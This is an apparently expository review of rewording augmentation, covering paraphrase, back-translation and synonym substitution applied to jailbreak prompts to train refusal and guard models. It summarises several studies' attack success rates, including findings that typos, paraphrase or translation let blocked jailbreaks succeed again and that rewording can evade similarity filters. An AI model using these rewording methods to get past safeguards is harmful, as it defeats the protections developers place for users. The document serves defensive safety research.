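# Paraphrase and Back-Translation Augmentation of Jailbreak Prompts for Safety Training

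## What rewording augmentation is and what it assumes

Rewording augmentation enlarges the set of examples that developers use to train a large language model's safeguards. It starts with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and rewords each one. A language model paraphrases the original, a machine translator translates it into another language and back, or a program replaces some of its words with synonyms. The original is called the seed attack, and the new versions are called rewordings. Developers add each rewording to the training set with its seed's label, usually "harmful" or "jailbreak", so no one has to label it separately.

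The technique comes from text classification, where practitioners have long altered film reviews and news items to get more training data from a small collection. Rewording a film review almost never changes whether it is positive or negative. It is less clear that a reworded jailbreak is still a jailbreak, because the original may have worked only because of its exact wording.

### What the reworded attacks train

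Reworded attacks are used to train two kinds of safeguard. Refusal training fine-tunes the language model itself to decline harmful requests, using examples that pair a harmful prompt, plain or disguised, with a refusal. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels the prompt, the response or both as safe or unsafe, so that the application can block what the guard flags. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) compares nine guard models from six families, including WildGuard, GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Five of the nine also predict whether a response is a refusal.

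Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, make the same distinction between fine-tuning and added detection layers, and they favour detection. In their view, fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and generally works only against known, intelligible attacks. They were building a detector themselves, and a detector trained on known attacks may also fail against new ones.

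Both safeguards need examples, and people find jailbreaks slowly. Hawkins and colleagues drew on two public collections, one with 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and the other with 78 jailbreaks. Some kinds of attack have very few examples. Among the prompts they list by tactic, 112 used character role-play, two used logical reasoning, two used simulated program execution, and none used two other tactics.

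In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report that they found their first successful attacks on Gemini by hand. They then stopped using hand-writing as their main method because it was slow and laborious, covered attacks unevenly, and could not keep pace with model development. They studied indirect prompt injections, in which the malicious instruction sits in an e-mail or document that the model reads, but writing a jailbreak by hand takes about as much work. Rewording an existing attack takes less work. When developers reword a newly observed attack to respond to it quickly, this is called jailbreak proliferation.

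### Three ways to reword a sentence

The invented request below is harmless, but it has the two parts of a typical role-play jailbreak, a persona and a question.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Pretend you are a grumpy old baker and tell me how long I should knead the dough. |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Answer as a bad-tempered baker with decades at the oven: what's the right kneading time? |
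| Back-translation through Spanish | Pretend you're an old, grumpy baker and tell me how long I have to knead the dough. |
| Synonym substitution | Pretend you are a surly old baker and tell me how long I should knead the batter. |

The paraphrase changes the most. It turns a command into a question, makes the tone more casual, and drops the word "dough", though a reader would give the same answer. Language models are the newest of the three tools. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) describes back-translation as a popular way to paraphrase before language models, and *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of AugGPT, which prompts ChatGPT to rewrite the sentences of a dataset. Language models' output tends to be repetitive, so ten paraphrases may all differ greatly from the seed but still resemble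 one another. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) set out to correct this known weakness.

Back-translation usually keeps the order of ideas and changes function words, contractions and small turns of phrase. The term was used earlier for a method that translates text only once, without returning it to the original language. To improve an English-to-German translator, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, drew on 160 million German sentences that had no English counterpart. They machine-translated 3.6 million of these into English and trained on the pairs, with the synthetic English as input and the original German as output. Scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose by 2.8 to 3.4 points.

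Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018), in *QANet*, translated text from English to French and back to enlarge the training data for a reading-comprehension system. With five candidate translations in each direction, they got 25 versions of every sentence. In their example, "except for" became "with the exception of", which kept the meaning, but the "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" became the "Department of Preparatory Studies", which is a different department. They reworded only the passages, to avoid accidentally changing the meaning of the questions. In a jailbreak, the harmful request corresponds to the question, so a developer who back-translates the whole prompt risks changing what it asks for.

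Hawkins and colleagues noticed that back-translating their prompts through Spanish simplified them, so they substituted synonyms afterwards to restore some variety. In early experiments, that order gave better accuracy. The quality of back-translation also depends on whether the translation model was trained on similar text. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that on a task built from scientific text, back-translation left the classifier's F1 (a combined score for precision and recall) 7.5 points below a baseline without it, probably because the translation models had never trained on such text. Jailbreaks full of invented personas and mock system commands are also unusual text for a translation model, though these models have improved since 2020.

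Synonym substitution changes single words and keeps the sentence structure. The standard recipe comes from *EDA* (Easy Data Augmentation; Wei and Zou, 2019). For a sentence of l words, it picks n = αl words at random, skipping common ones such as "the", and replaces each with a random synonym from a dictionary. In their example, a "sad" comedy becomes "lamentable", and the "back roads of life" become the "backward road of life". Together with three other random edits, substitution added 3.0 percentage points of accuracy for classifiers with 500 training examples and 0.8 points with full datasets. Substitution hurt accuracy when α was high, and changing about one word in ten worked best across the four edits. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pretrained models, and today's guard models are pretrained.

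A dictionary doesn't indicate which sense of a word a sentence needs, so replacing words with their listed synonyms can turn "dough" into "batter". *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), a study of Hausa and Fongbe, warns that such rules may not preserve meaning in complex sentences. One variant masks random words and uses a language model such as BERT to fill the gaps. The result reads smoothly, but a likely word may not be a synonym. For example, "opens" fits most gaps that "closes" fits.

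Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, compared paraphrase and back-translation on short Reddit comments. They measured change in wording with Jaccard dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the fraction of the two texts' distinct words that appear in both. They measured closeness of meaning with the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, where 1 is the maximum.

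| Method | Change of wording | Closeness of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Back-translation, DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Back-translation, MarianMT | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Back-translation, GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 |

In the first three rows, outputs with more new words have lower measured similarity, as expected. In the last two rows, the round-trip translation largely failed. The GPT-4-turbo output was on average more than twice as long as the original and bore almost no relation to it, so the model was probably doing something other than translating. A developer who added those texts to a training set as back-translations would have attached the original labels to new content. These comments averaged about a dozen words, while a jailbreak can run to many sentences, which creates more opportunities for error.

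### The assumption about labels

All three methods rest on one condition. Write x for a seed, T for the rewording method and y(x) for the correct label of x. Augmentation is valid if

y(T(x)) = y(x)

for every copy that T can produce. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, state this as a formal requirement. Their method, UDA, uses back-translation on unlabelled text and trains a classifier to give the same output for both wordings, an approach called consistency training.

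Researchers often assume the condition holds without checking it. Wei and Zou tested it by running original and altered sentences through a classifier trained without augmentation and plotting its internal representations. The altered sentences were close to their originals. This is mild evidence, since a classifier can represent two sentences similarly even when a person would notice a difference in meaning.

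Xie and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that suggests how far rewording can extend a set of labelled examples. Two texts are linked if T can turn one into the other. If T never changes a label, one labelled example determines the label of every text connected to it by a chain of links, and of no other text. Suppose that a group of connected texts has no links to any others and accounts for a share p of the examples people collect. Then m independently collected examples all miss the group with probability (1 − p)^m. If the group is a kind of jailbreak that makes up 1% of attacks, 100 seeds miss it about 37% of the time. Rewording each seed a thousand times does not lower that probability, because paraphrasing a role-play prompt does not turn it into an enciphered one. Plain augmentation covers less than the argument allows, since it labels only the texts directly linked to each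 seed. The argument does not account for neural networks' ability to generalise between unlike examples, so it describes only what the added data guarantee, and a trained model may do better.

### Intent and force

The condition is harder to meet for a jailbreak than for a film review. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a harmful request inside a framing, such as role-play, that leaves the intent unchanged but makes the model less likely to refuse. Rewording can change the intent or weaken the framing. A reworded prompt preserves intent if it still asks for the same harmful thing. Its adversarial force is its ability to get past a given model's safeguards. Unlike intent, which depends only on the text, adversarial force also depends on the model, so a prompt that works against one model may fail against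 the next version.

| | Force kept | Force lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intent preserved | A working attack for the same request. The label is right and the example exposes a current weakness. | A harmful request that the model already refuses. The label is right, but refusal training learns little from it. |
| Intent lost | The framing still gets past the safeguards, but the request has drifted. If the new request is harmless, the label "harmful" is wrong. | Garbled or harmless text with no power over the model. The label is wrong and teaches over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of harmless requests. |

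How important it is for a rewording to keep the original prompt's force depends on what the label means. For a guard that flags harmful requests, the rewording only has to keep the harmful intent, so a weak one is still a correct example. For a detector that separates jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, a rewording that has lost its framing may still be harmful without being a jailbreak in any useful sense. Some seeds in the collections that Hawkins and colleagues used are templates with a blank where the request goes. Such a template has no harmful intent until somebody fills it in, so a rewording can preserve only its framing.

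Rewording can also make a prompt a stronger attack. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) lists replacing sensitive words with synonyms ("pilfer" for "steal") and translating into other languages among the ways to attack a model.

### How experiments measure success

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer according to a stated judge. For N reworded attacks,

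ASR = (1/N) Σ J(rᵢ, M(T(xᵢ))),

where rᵢ is the plain request behind seed xᵢ, M(·) is the model's answer, and J is 1 if the answer fulfils the request and 0 if it does not. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, define success in this way, against the original clean request. A rewording then counts only if it kept both intent and force, and a low ASR does not reveal which of the two went missing. Wei and colleagues sort outcomes more finely, into refusals, on-topic answers and a third class for cases where the model misunderstood the prompt or answered something else. A large third class points to lost intent.

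Attack success rates from different papers are seldom comparable. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a successful attack. Shi and colleagues report the best attack that each search method found, which gives higher numbers than averaging over all the attacks it found.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a guard wrongly flags. Measuring it requires a separate test set of harmless prompts. A high detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a guard that blocks everything detects every attack. Shi and colleagues set one of their filters to a false-positive rate of 1% and considered even that high.

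The choice of test attacks matters as much as the metric. A test prompt can be a held-out rewording, which rewords a seed attack in a way absent from training, or a held-out strategy, which uses a kind of attack absent from training. Hawkins and colleagues tested held-out strategies by removing every example of one tactic, such as appeals to ethics, from the training data and testing only on those examples. If a developer rewords the seeds before randomly splitting the data into training and test sets, near-copies of the same seed end up in both sets, and the score partly measures memorization.

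Gemini's measured robustness depended heavily on the test. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on automatically generated injection attacks. On a fixed set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, attack success rate (ASR) fell from 92% to 18%. They then searched for new attacks on the trained model. The strongest search method reached an ASR of 53.6% in a scenario with an e-mail tool that had appeared in training, and 94.6% in one with a calendar tool that had not. In the calendar scenario, ASR fell much more for two weaker methods, reaching zero for one of them, so the training partly carried over.

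### Two defences with similar names

Paraphrase and backtranslation are also names for defences that are applied when the model is used and involve no training. In the paraphrase defence, a second model rewords each prompt before the main model sees it, in the hope that any attack in it will stop working. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that this brought ASR on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, back to near its baseline but made answers somewhat worse. According to the paper, an attacker with access to the model's internals could probably adapt. Shi and colleagues found paraphrasing only marginally useful against injected instructions in Gemini.

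In the defence of Wang and colleagues, the main model first answers the prompt. A language model then reads only the answer and guesses what request could have produced it, with no translation between human languages. The main model receives the guessed request, and if it refuses, the system also refuses the original prompt. The guess tends to state the harmful request plainly, because the model making it never receives the attacker's wording. A filter skips the check when the guess fits the answer badly, which reduces over-refusal.

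Wang and colleagues compared both defences on Vicuna-13B, an open model with weak safety training. They report the share of attacks stopped, which is converted to attack success rate (ASR) in the table. The GCG attack appends an optimised string of characters to the request. PAIR uses a language model to write and refine attacks in ordinary prose. In this comparison, the defence was in place while PAIR searched for attacks.

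| Attack | No defence | Paraphrase | Backtranslation defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 16% | 2% |
| PAIR | 92% | 96% | 44% |

Paraphrasing prompts as a defence breaks attacks that depend on an exact string. It had no effect on attacks written in ordinary prose and tuned with the defence running, and against one well-known fixed jailbreak prefix the model did worse than with no defence. This is mildly encouraging for augmentation, since the jailbreaks that people write are mostly prose and may also still work after rewording. The backtranslation defence did better, but it roughly doubled the time per harmless prompt and lowered Vicuna's answer quality from 6.80 to 6.34 on a ten-point scale. It also relies on the model already refusing the plain request, and Wang and colleagues concede that attacks written in cipher may get past it.

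## Whether reworded attacks still work: measurements on human-written jailbreaks

In a 2023 test, rewording jailbreaks that ChatGPT had begun to block more than tripled their success rate, but in a 2026 test, rewording reduced the success rate by more than two thirds. Neither test shows how often a single rewording of a working jailbreak also works, which is the number a developer would most want before enlarging a training set.

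### Blocked jailbreaks that worked again

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Platform users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and giving it a persona without restrictions. Hawkins and colleagues later used this collection for their detector.

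To measure how well these prompts worked, Shen and colleagues grouped similar ones and took five from each of the 11 main groups: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, from malware to tailored financial advice. The team asked the model every question five times with each of the 55 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak's ASR is an average over 1,950 answers. They used ChatGLM, an open language model, to judge whether each response answered the question. Its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time on a sample of 400 responses.

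They ran the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT.

| GPT-3.5 version, 2023 | Plain questions | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

In the November version, the success rates of 39 of the 55 jailbreaks fell below 10%. Jailbreaks that had stopped working drew refusals even when the question attached to them was "what is the result of 1 + 1". Questions asked without a jailbreak were answered as often as before. The text of the jailbreaks, rather than the harmful requests, was therefore triggering the new refusals. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. How it worked is unknown, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other safeguards.

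They then reworded the jailbreaks and tried them again. For back-translation, they translated the prompts from English to Chinese and back with Opus-MT, an open translation model. For paraphrase, they gave an earlier version of GPT-3.5 two rewriting instructions. They also inserted random typos.

| Rewording | Average ASR | Average attempts | ASR of the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
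| None | 10.3% | – | 47.7% |
| Back-translation | 34.4% | 8.8 | 60.0% |
| Paraphrase, first instruction | 37.6% | 8.4 | 68.7% |
| Paraphrase, second instruction | 35.9% | 8.8 | 71.4% |
| Typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 7.1 | 77.8% |

Misspelling one word in twenty worked about as well as rewriting the whole prompt. That would make sense if the safeguard matched prompts against known jailbreaks, since even a small change could then prevent a match.

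The reported ASR most likely describes only the rewordings that beat the original jailbreak's success rate, in which case the average over all rewordings would be lower. The column of attempts suggests this, because Shen and colleagues define it as the average number of rewordings they needed before one beat the original. They do not state a maximum number of attempts, or how they counted a jailbreak whose rewordings never did better.

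If every back-translation of a jailbreak had the same independent chance of beating the original, needing 8.8 attempts on average would imply a chance of about 11% (1/8.8) per attempt. If Shen and colleagues stopped some searches early, the chance was lower. For the 39 jailbreaks that started with success rates below 10%, a reworded version could also beat the original and still rarely succeed. The most effective jailbreak needed fewer attempts, 3.3 with back-translation and 1.6 with the second paraphrase instruction, so some jailbreaks seem to survive rewording much better than others.

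On the November version, plain questions asked without a jailbreak had an ASR of 41.6%, higher than the average for any of the rewording methods. This is partly because the question set included topics that GPT-3.5 rarely refused. In March it answered 97% of the plain questions on political lobbying but only 5% of those on illegal activity. Jailbreaks have far more room to raise the ASR on the second topic than on the first, but Shen and colleagues give no breakdown by topic after rewording. On average, rewording removed much of the penalty for using a recognised jailbreak, but there is no clear evidence that it restored the advantage the jailbreak once gave. The most effective jailbreak was an exception. Its paraphrases reached 69% and 71%, well above the plain questions, so at least some reworded jailbreaks remained effective.

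### One try or the best of several

The number of attempts matters because small chances add up quickly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

A rewording method that works on 5% of tries has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a more extreme case, in which a 1% chance per try becomes about a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 tries. They argue that one-try and best-of-several rates estimate different quantities, and that comparing them is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

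The formula is only an illustration, because some requests and seeds are much easier than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success as varying from request to request. For a given average success rate, this variation lowers the chance that at least one of several tries works. If half of a developer's seeds produce working rewordings 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 5%, but ten tries succeed for about 33% of seeds instead of 40%. If 5% of seeds always produce working rewordings and the rest never do, ten tries succeed no more often than one.

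Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) that the number of tries allowed can determine which attack looks stronger. They compared an attack that repeatedly rephrases a harmful request with DeepInception, which places the request in a fixed science-fiction template. On Vicuna-7B, rephrasing led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses and DeepInception only one. When each could draw five, rephrasing trailed by 50 percentage points. The second comparison also cut the rephrasing attack from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

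They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B with no jailbreak and no rewording. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 answers per request at a common default setting for randomness, 25 of the 50 requests succeeded under the strictest judging procedure for this case. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, but the result shows that repetition alone can substantially raise the measured success rate. An experiment that measures whether rewording succeeds within many attempts therefore needs a control that sends the original wording just as many times.

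Repetition probably distorted the ChatGPT results less. If each rewording was tested on the full set of questions, its success rate was an average over many answers, so one lucky answer could hardly have raised it above the original's. Selection would then have found wordings that really were stronger. That is useful to an attacker, who needs only one working prompt. But a developer who adds the rewordings to a training set without testing them first also adds the ones that don't work.

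A developer may also care how consistently an attack works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if all its attempts succeed. An attack that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only about 35% of the time, so this measure separates reliable attacks from lucky ones.

### Synonym substitution against an updating filter

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, reworded jailbreaks to see whether the reworded versions could evade a filter the team had built. The filter first checks whether a prompt resembles any of about 2,400 known jailbreaks, some of them from the 2023 ChatGPT study. If the prompt passes, a language model compares it with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. Prompts that pass both checks reach the target, ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model the team chose for its weak safety training.

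GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms in each of 1,440 jailbreaks until the similarity search no longer flagged the prompt, for up to 20 rounds. The counts below for the original prompts are reconstructed from percentages.

| Stage | Original prompts | After synonym substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Passed the similarity search | Not reported | 232 (16.1%) |
| Passed both input checks | About 99 (6.9%) | 48 (3.3%) |
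| Obtained a harmful answer | About 71 (4.9%) | 20 (1.4%) |

Chang and colleagues suggest that changing the prompts to look less familiar may have weakened the features that made them work. Of the 232 prompts that passed the similarity search, 20 succeeded. That is 8.6%, well above 4.9%, but it doesn't contradict their suggestion because the two percentages have different denominators. The 4.9% is almost certainly a share of all 1,440 original prompts, because the 6.9% beside it is exactly 100% minus the filter's reported input detection rate of 93.1%, and the overall detection rate of 93.9% equals the unweighted average over nine types of attack, which at 160 prompts each make 1,440.

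Among prompts that reached the same stage, the reworded ones did worse than the originals at every stage. Substitution raised the number of prompts that passed the similarity search to 232, so fewer than 232 originals had passed it. About 71 of those originals succeeded, a rate of at least 31%, compared with 8.6% for the reworded prompts. Among prompts that passed both input checks, about 72% of the originals obtained a harmful answer, compared with 42% of the reworded ones.

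The filter let through about half as many reworded prompts as originals, and those that reached the model succeeded about 0.6 times as often. Both differences contributed to the overall fall in success, but only the second supports Chang and colleagues' explanation. Even that evidence is uncertain, because the original and reworded prompts that passed the filter may be different kinds of attack. Running both sets on ChatGLM3-6B with the filter switched off would test the explanation more directly, but they do not report doing so.

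The experiment also provides little evidence about human-written jailbreaks. Only two of the nine types, AIM and DevMode, are role-play templates of the kind that users share online. Others encode the request as a string of characters, which has no synonyms, or come from automated searches. The full system caught every AIM and DevMode prompt in its original form. The detection rates for each type imply that about five in six of the originals it missed came from PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to write attacks. The successful originals were therefore probably mostly machine-written prose. Chang and colleagues do not report results for each type after substitution.

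### When the swaps have to keep the meaning

The clearest evidence on how synonym substitution affects meaning is older and comes from text classification. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines TextFooler, a program that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. In one successful attack on a film-review classifier, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output switched from positive to negative, but a human reader might well judge the new wording negative too.

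Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of a second program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors after the changes than before.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. Both versions measure how close two words are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. The strict version raised the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. It also required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences and rejected swaps that introduced grammatical errors. They used human ratings to choose both similarity thresholds, and the new texts averaged about 4 on the scale. The targets were BERT models trained to classify reviews or to judge whether one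 sentence follows from another.

| Test set | ASR, TextFooler | ASR, strict version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the original success therefore depended on swaps that the strict rules excluded, mainly through the requirement on individual words. Removing that requirement raised the strict version's success rate on Yelp reviews from 5.3% to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. Even the low success rates may be slightly too high. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that the grammar checker cannot detect some wrongly inflected verbs, and that the strict version's attacks often exploit this gap.

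These classifiers have no safety training, so the percentages are little evidence of how often a reworded jailbreak would work on a chat model. Rewording that changes a film review's meaning can also count as a successful attack, because the classifier's new answer no longer matches the old label, whereas a jailbreak that loses its request should count as a failure, provided that the judge compares the answer with the original request.

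If a judge only looks for refusal phrases, prompts that have lost their harmful intent inflate the success rate for jailbreaks too. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, this kind of judge counted 96.0% of requests as successful, while a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted 2.7%. Of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed, 31 merely translated the request back into English. A developer who used the first judge to select working rewordings would keep many that had produced nothing harmful.

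Morris and colleagues also trained on the altered texts. From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful attacks and the strict version produced 825. They added each set to the original training data and attacked the new classifiers. Neither set significantly changed the classifiers' robustness. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the strict version's examples slightly raised it. Checking that the altered texts kept their meaning therefore avoided a small loss of accuracy, but it did not make training on them an effective defence.

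### Single tries on newer models

Data on how often reworded human-written jailbreaks still work in a single try are hard to find for models from 2025 or 2026, and the nearest results concern other attacks. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten paraphrases of each malicious instruction, once each, against Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as a coding agent. All ten worked through one delivery route and none through another, just as with the originals. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a one-shot attack that recasts harmful requests as persuasive appeals succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5.

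The coding-agent result suggests that the way an attack is delivered can matter far more than its wording. But the result comes from only ten runs, and a method with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. The persuasion rates have no matching seed attacks, so they show how susceptible the models were to one kind of rewriting but not how effective a jailbreak remains after it is reworded.

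### Target, selection rule and number of tries

| Test | Target | Which rewordings counted | Tries against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with a safeguard that blocked known jailbreaks | Probably those that beat the original's success rate | About 7 to 10 rewordings per jailbreak on average |
| Chang and colleagues | ChatGLM3-6B behind a filter for known jailbreaks and known strategies | Those that no longer resembled known jailbreaks | Apparently one |
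| Morris and colleagues, strict version | BERT classifiers with no safeguard | Those that changed the classifier's answer and passed the checks on meaning and grammar | About 27 queries per short film review |

Rewording could help more against some targets than others. OpenAI's safeguard had already cut the success rate of the ChatGPT jailbreaks to 10.3%, apparently by recognising their text, so rewording them could get past it. The filter in the 2026 test also checked for the strategy behind a prompt, which synonyms leave mostly intact. Neither setting matches the situation of a developer who has just observed a new attack that works. Such an attack starts with a high success rate, so rewording can weaken it more than it can weaken a seed that a safeguard already blocks.

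The two studies also selected prompts differently. Shen and colleagues searched for rewordings that worked better than the original, while Chang and colleagues wanted rewordings that looked different, whether or not they still worked. Chang and colleagues used their 20 rounds to try to get past the similarity search, and only the final version of a prompt could go on to ChatGLM3-6B. Their 1.4% could not have fallen if they had tried every round's version on the model and kept the best. Shen and colleagues' 34% to 38% would probably have fallen if they had averaged over every rewording they made.

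## Back-translation with a test of each attack: the MLJailDe dataset

Developers can check whether a reworded attack still works by trying it on a model before training on it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, did this while building MLJailDe, a guard model that labels prompts in 11 languages as jailbreaks or benign. Developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other major languages, and examples of jailbreaks in smaller languages are scarce. Jiang and colleagues therefore translated English jailbreaks and kept only the translations that preserved the meaning and still drew a harmful answer. Readers can calculate how many translations passed from the published counts.

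### Where the English prompts came from

The English prompts came from the dataset described in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated samples from only 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them. To imitate what people would have tried each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates at random, favouring those whose votes were high or rising fast. The other 900 jailbreaks come mostly from the collection of Shen and colleagues. Piet and colleagues relabelled that collection by hand because many of its prompts lacked a harmful request or were role-play scenarios that suited only one purpose. They then added a different harmful request to each template that lacked one.

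The jailbreaks' dates made it possible to measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated. A detector trained on the first month of data caught 95.8% of the later jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining it every week on its own predictions raised the detection rate to 99.7%. The retrained detector did far worse on two automated attack methods absent from the dataset, catching 14% of successful GCG attacks and 10% of successful AutoDAN attacks.

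Jiang and colleagues drew 300 jailbreaks and 300 benign prompts at random, without using the dates. They set aside 30 of each for testing, which left 270 of each for training. They translated the 60 test prompts into ten other languages with Google Translate and checked the translations by hand. With the English versions, this made 330 jailbreaks and 330 benign prompts for testing.

A random split of this dataset almost certainly puts the same templates in both training and test sets. If the 76 templates were equally common, about 94% of the test jailbreaks drawn from them would share a template with a training example. The test therefore mostly measures whether the detector recognises familiar templates with new requests.

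### How the pipeline works

The ten added languages are Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. For each training prompt and each language, the pipeline has five steps:

1. A language model translates the English prompt into the target language three times, to get three different versions.
2. Each version goes back into English through a second translation.
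3. A scoring function rates from 1 to 5 how closely each back-translation matches the original prompt. Jiang and colleagues discard versions that score below 4.
4. The remaining versions face a test of function. For a jailbreak, a target model answers the foreign-language version, and the answer, translated into English, must score above 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. For a benign prompt, the model's answers to the original and to the back-translation must match with a score of at least 4.
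5. The foreign-language version with the highest score joins the training set. If none of the three passes, the training set gains nothing for that prompt and language.

Back-translation usually produces the new training text, but Jiang and colleagues use it only as a quality check and keep the foreign-language version. This check can pass a bad translation, since one that left whole passages in English would come back almost unchanged and score well. It can also reject a good translation because of a mistake in translating it back into English.

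### How many translations survived

The final training set has 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 benign prompts. English accounts for 21.8% of the jailbreaks and 12.1% of the benign prompts, which matches 270 originals in each class. Subtracting the originals from each total gives the number of translations that passed, and the percentages reported for each language give the range across languages.

| | Jailbreaks | Benign prompts |
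|---|---|---|
| English originals | 270 | 270 |
| Pairs of one prompt and one language | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Translations kept | about 969 | about 1,962 |
| Share of pairs that survived | 36% | 73% |
| Lowest and highest share for a single language | 31% to 41% | 59% to 80% |

Even the worst language for benign prompts did better than the best language for jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra requirement that jailbreaks still trigger a harmful answer after translation. That requirement probably explains much of the gap, but the tests for the two classes also differed. The target model had to understand a jailbreak in Burmese, but it only had to answer the English back-translation of a benign prompt. Jailbreaks may also be harder to translate, because they are often long and a safety-trained translation model may refuse some of them. Jiang and colleagues do not report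 how many translations failed at each step, so it is unclear how many of the 1,731 missing jailbreak pairs lost their meaning and how many stopped working as jailbreaks.

### What the 36% measures

The 36% figure counts a pair as surviving if at least one of three translations passed, so the rate for a single translation could be anywhere from 12% (if exactly one passed in every surviving pair) to 36% (if all three always passed or failed together). It would be about 14% if the translations passed independently with equal chances, but versions of the same prompt probably tend to pass or fail together, so the true rate is likely to be higher.

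The 36% also has an uncertain baseline. All 270 English jailbreaks went into the training set, and Jiang and colleagues don't report testing whether those originals worked on the target model. If an original never worked, its translation would count as a loss even though translation didn't break it.

Piet and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Their monitoring system can catch a jailbreak only if it draws a harmful answer from Mistral-7B, a small open model. The system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew such an answer and 81.5% of all jailbreaks, which implies about 85% of the dataset worked on that model. If the target in the MLJailDe pipeline was equally easy to break, and translation never made a failed attack work, about 42% of the pairs that started with a working jailbreak survived. On a better-defended target, such as the late-2023 version of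 GPT-3.5 on which similar jailbreaks mostly failed, 36% would mean that translation had made many attacks stronger.

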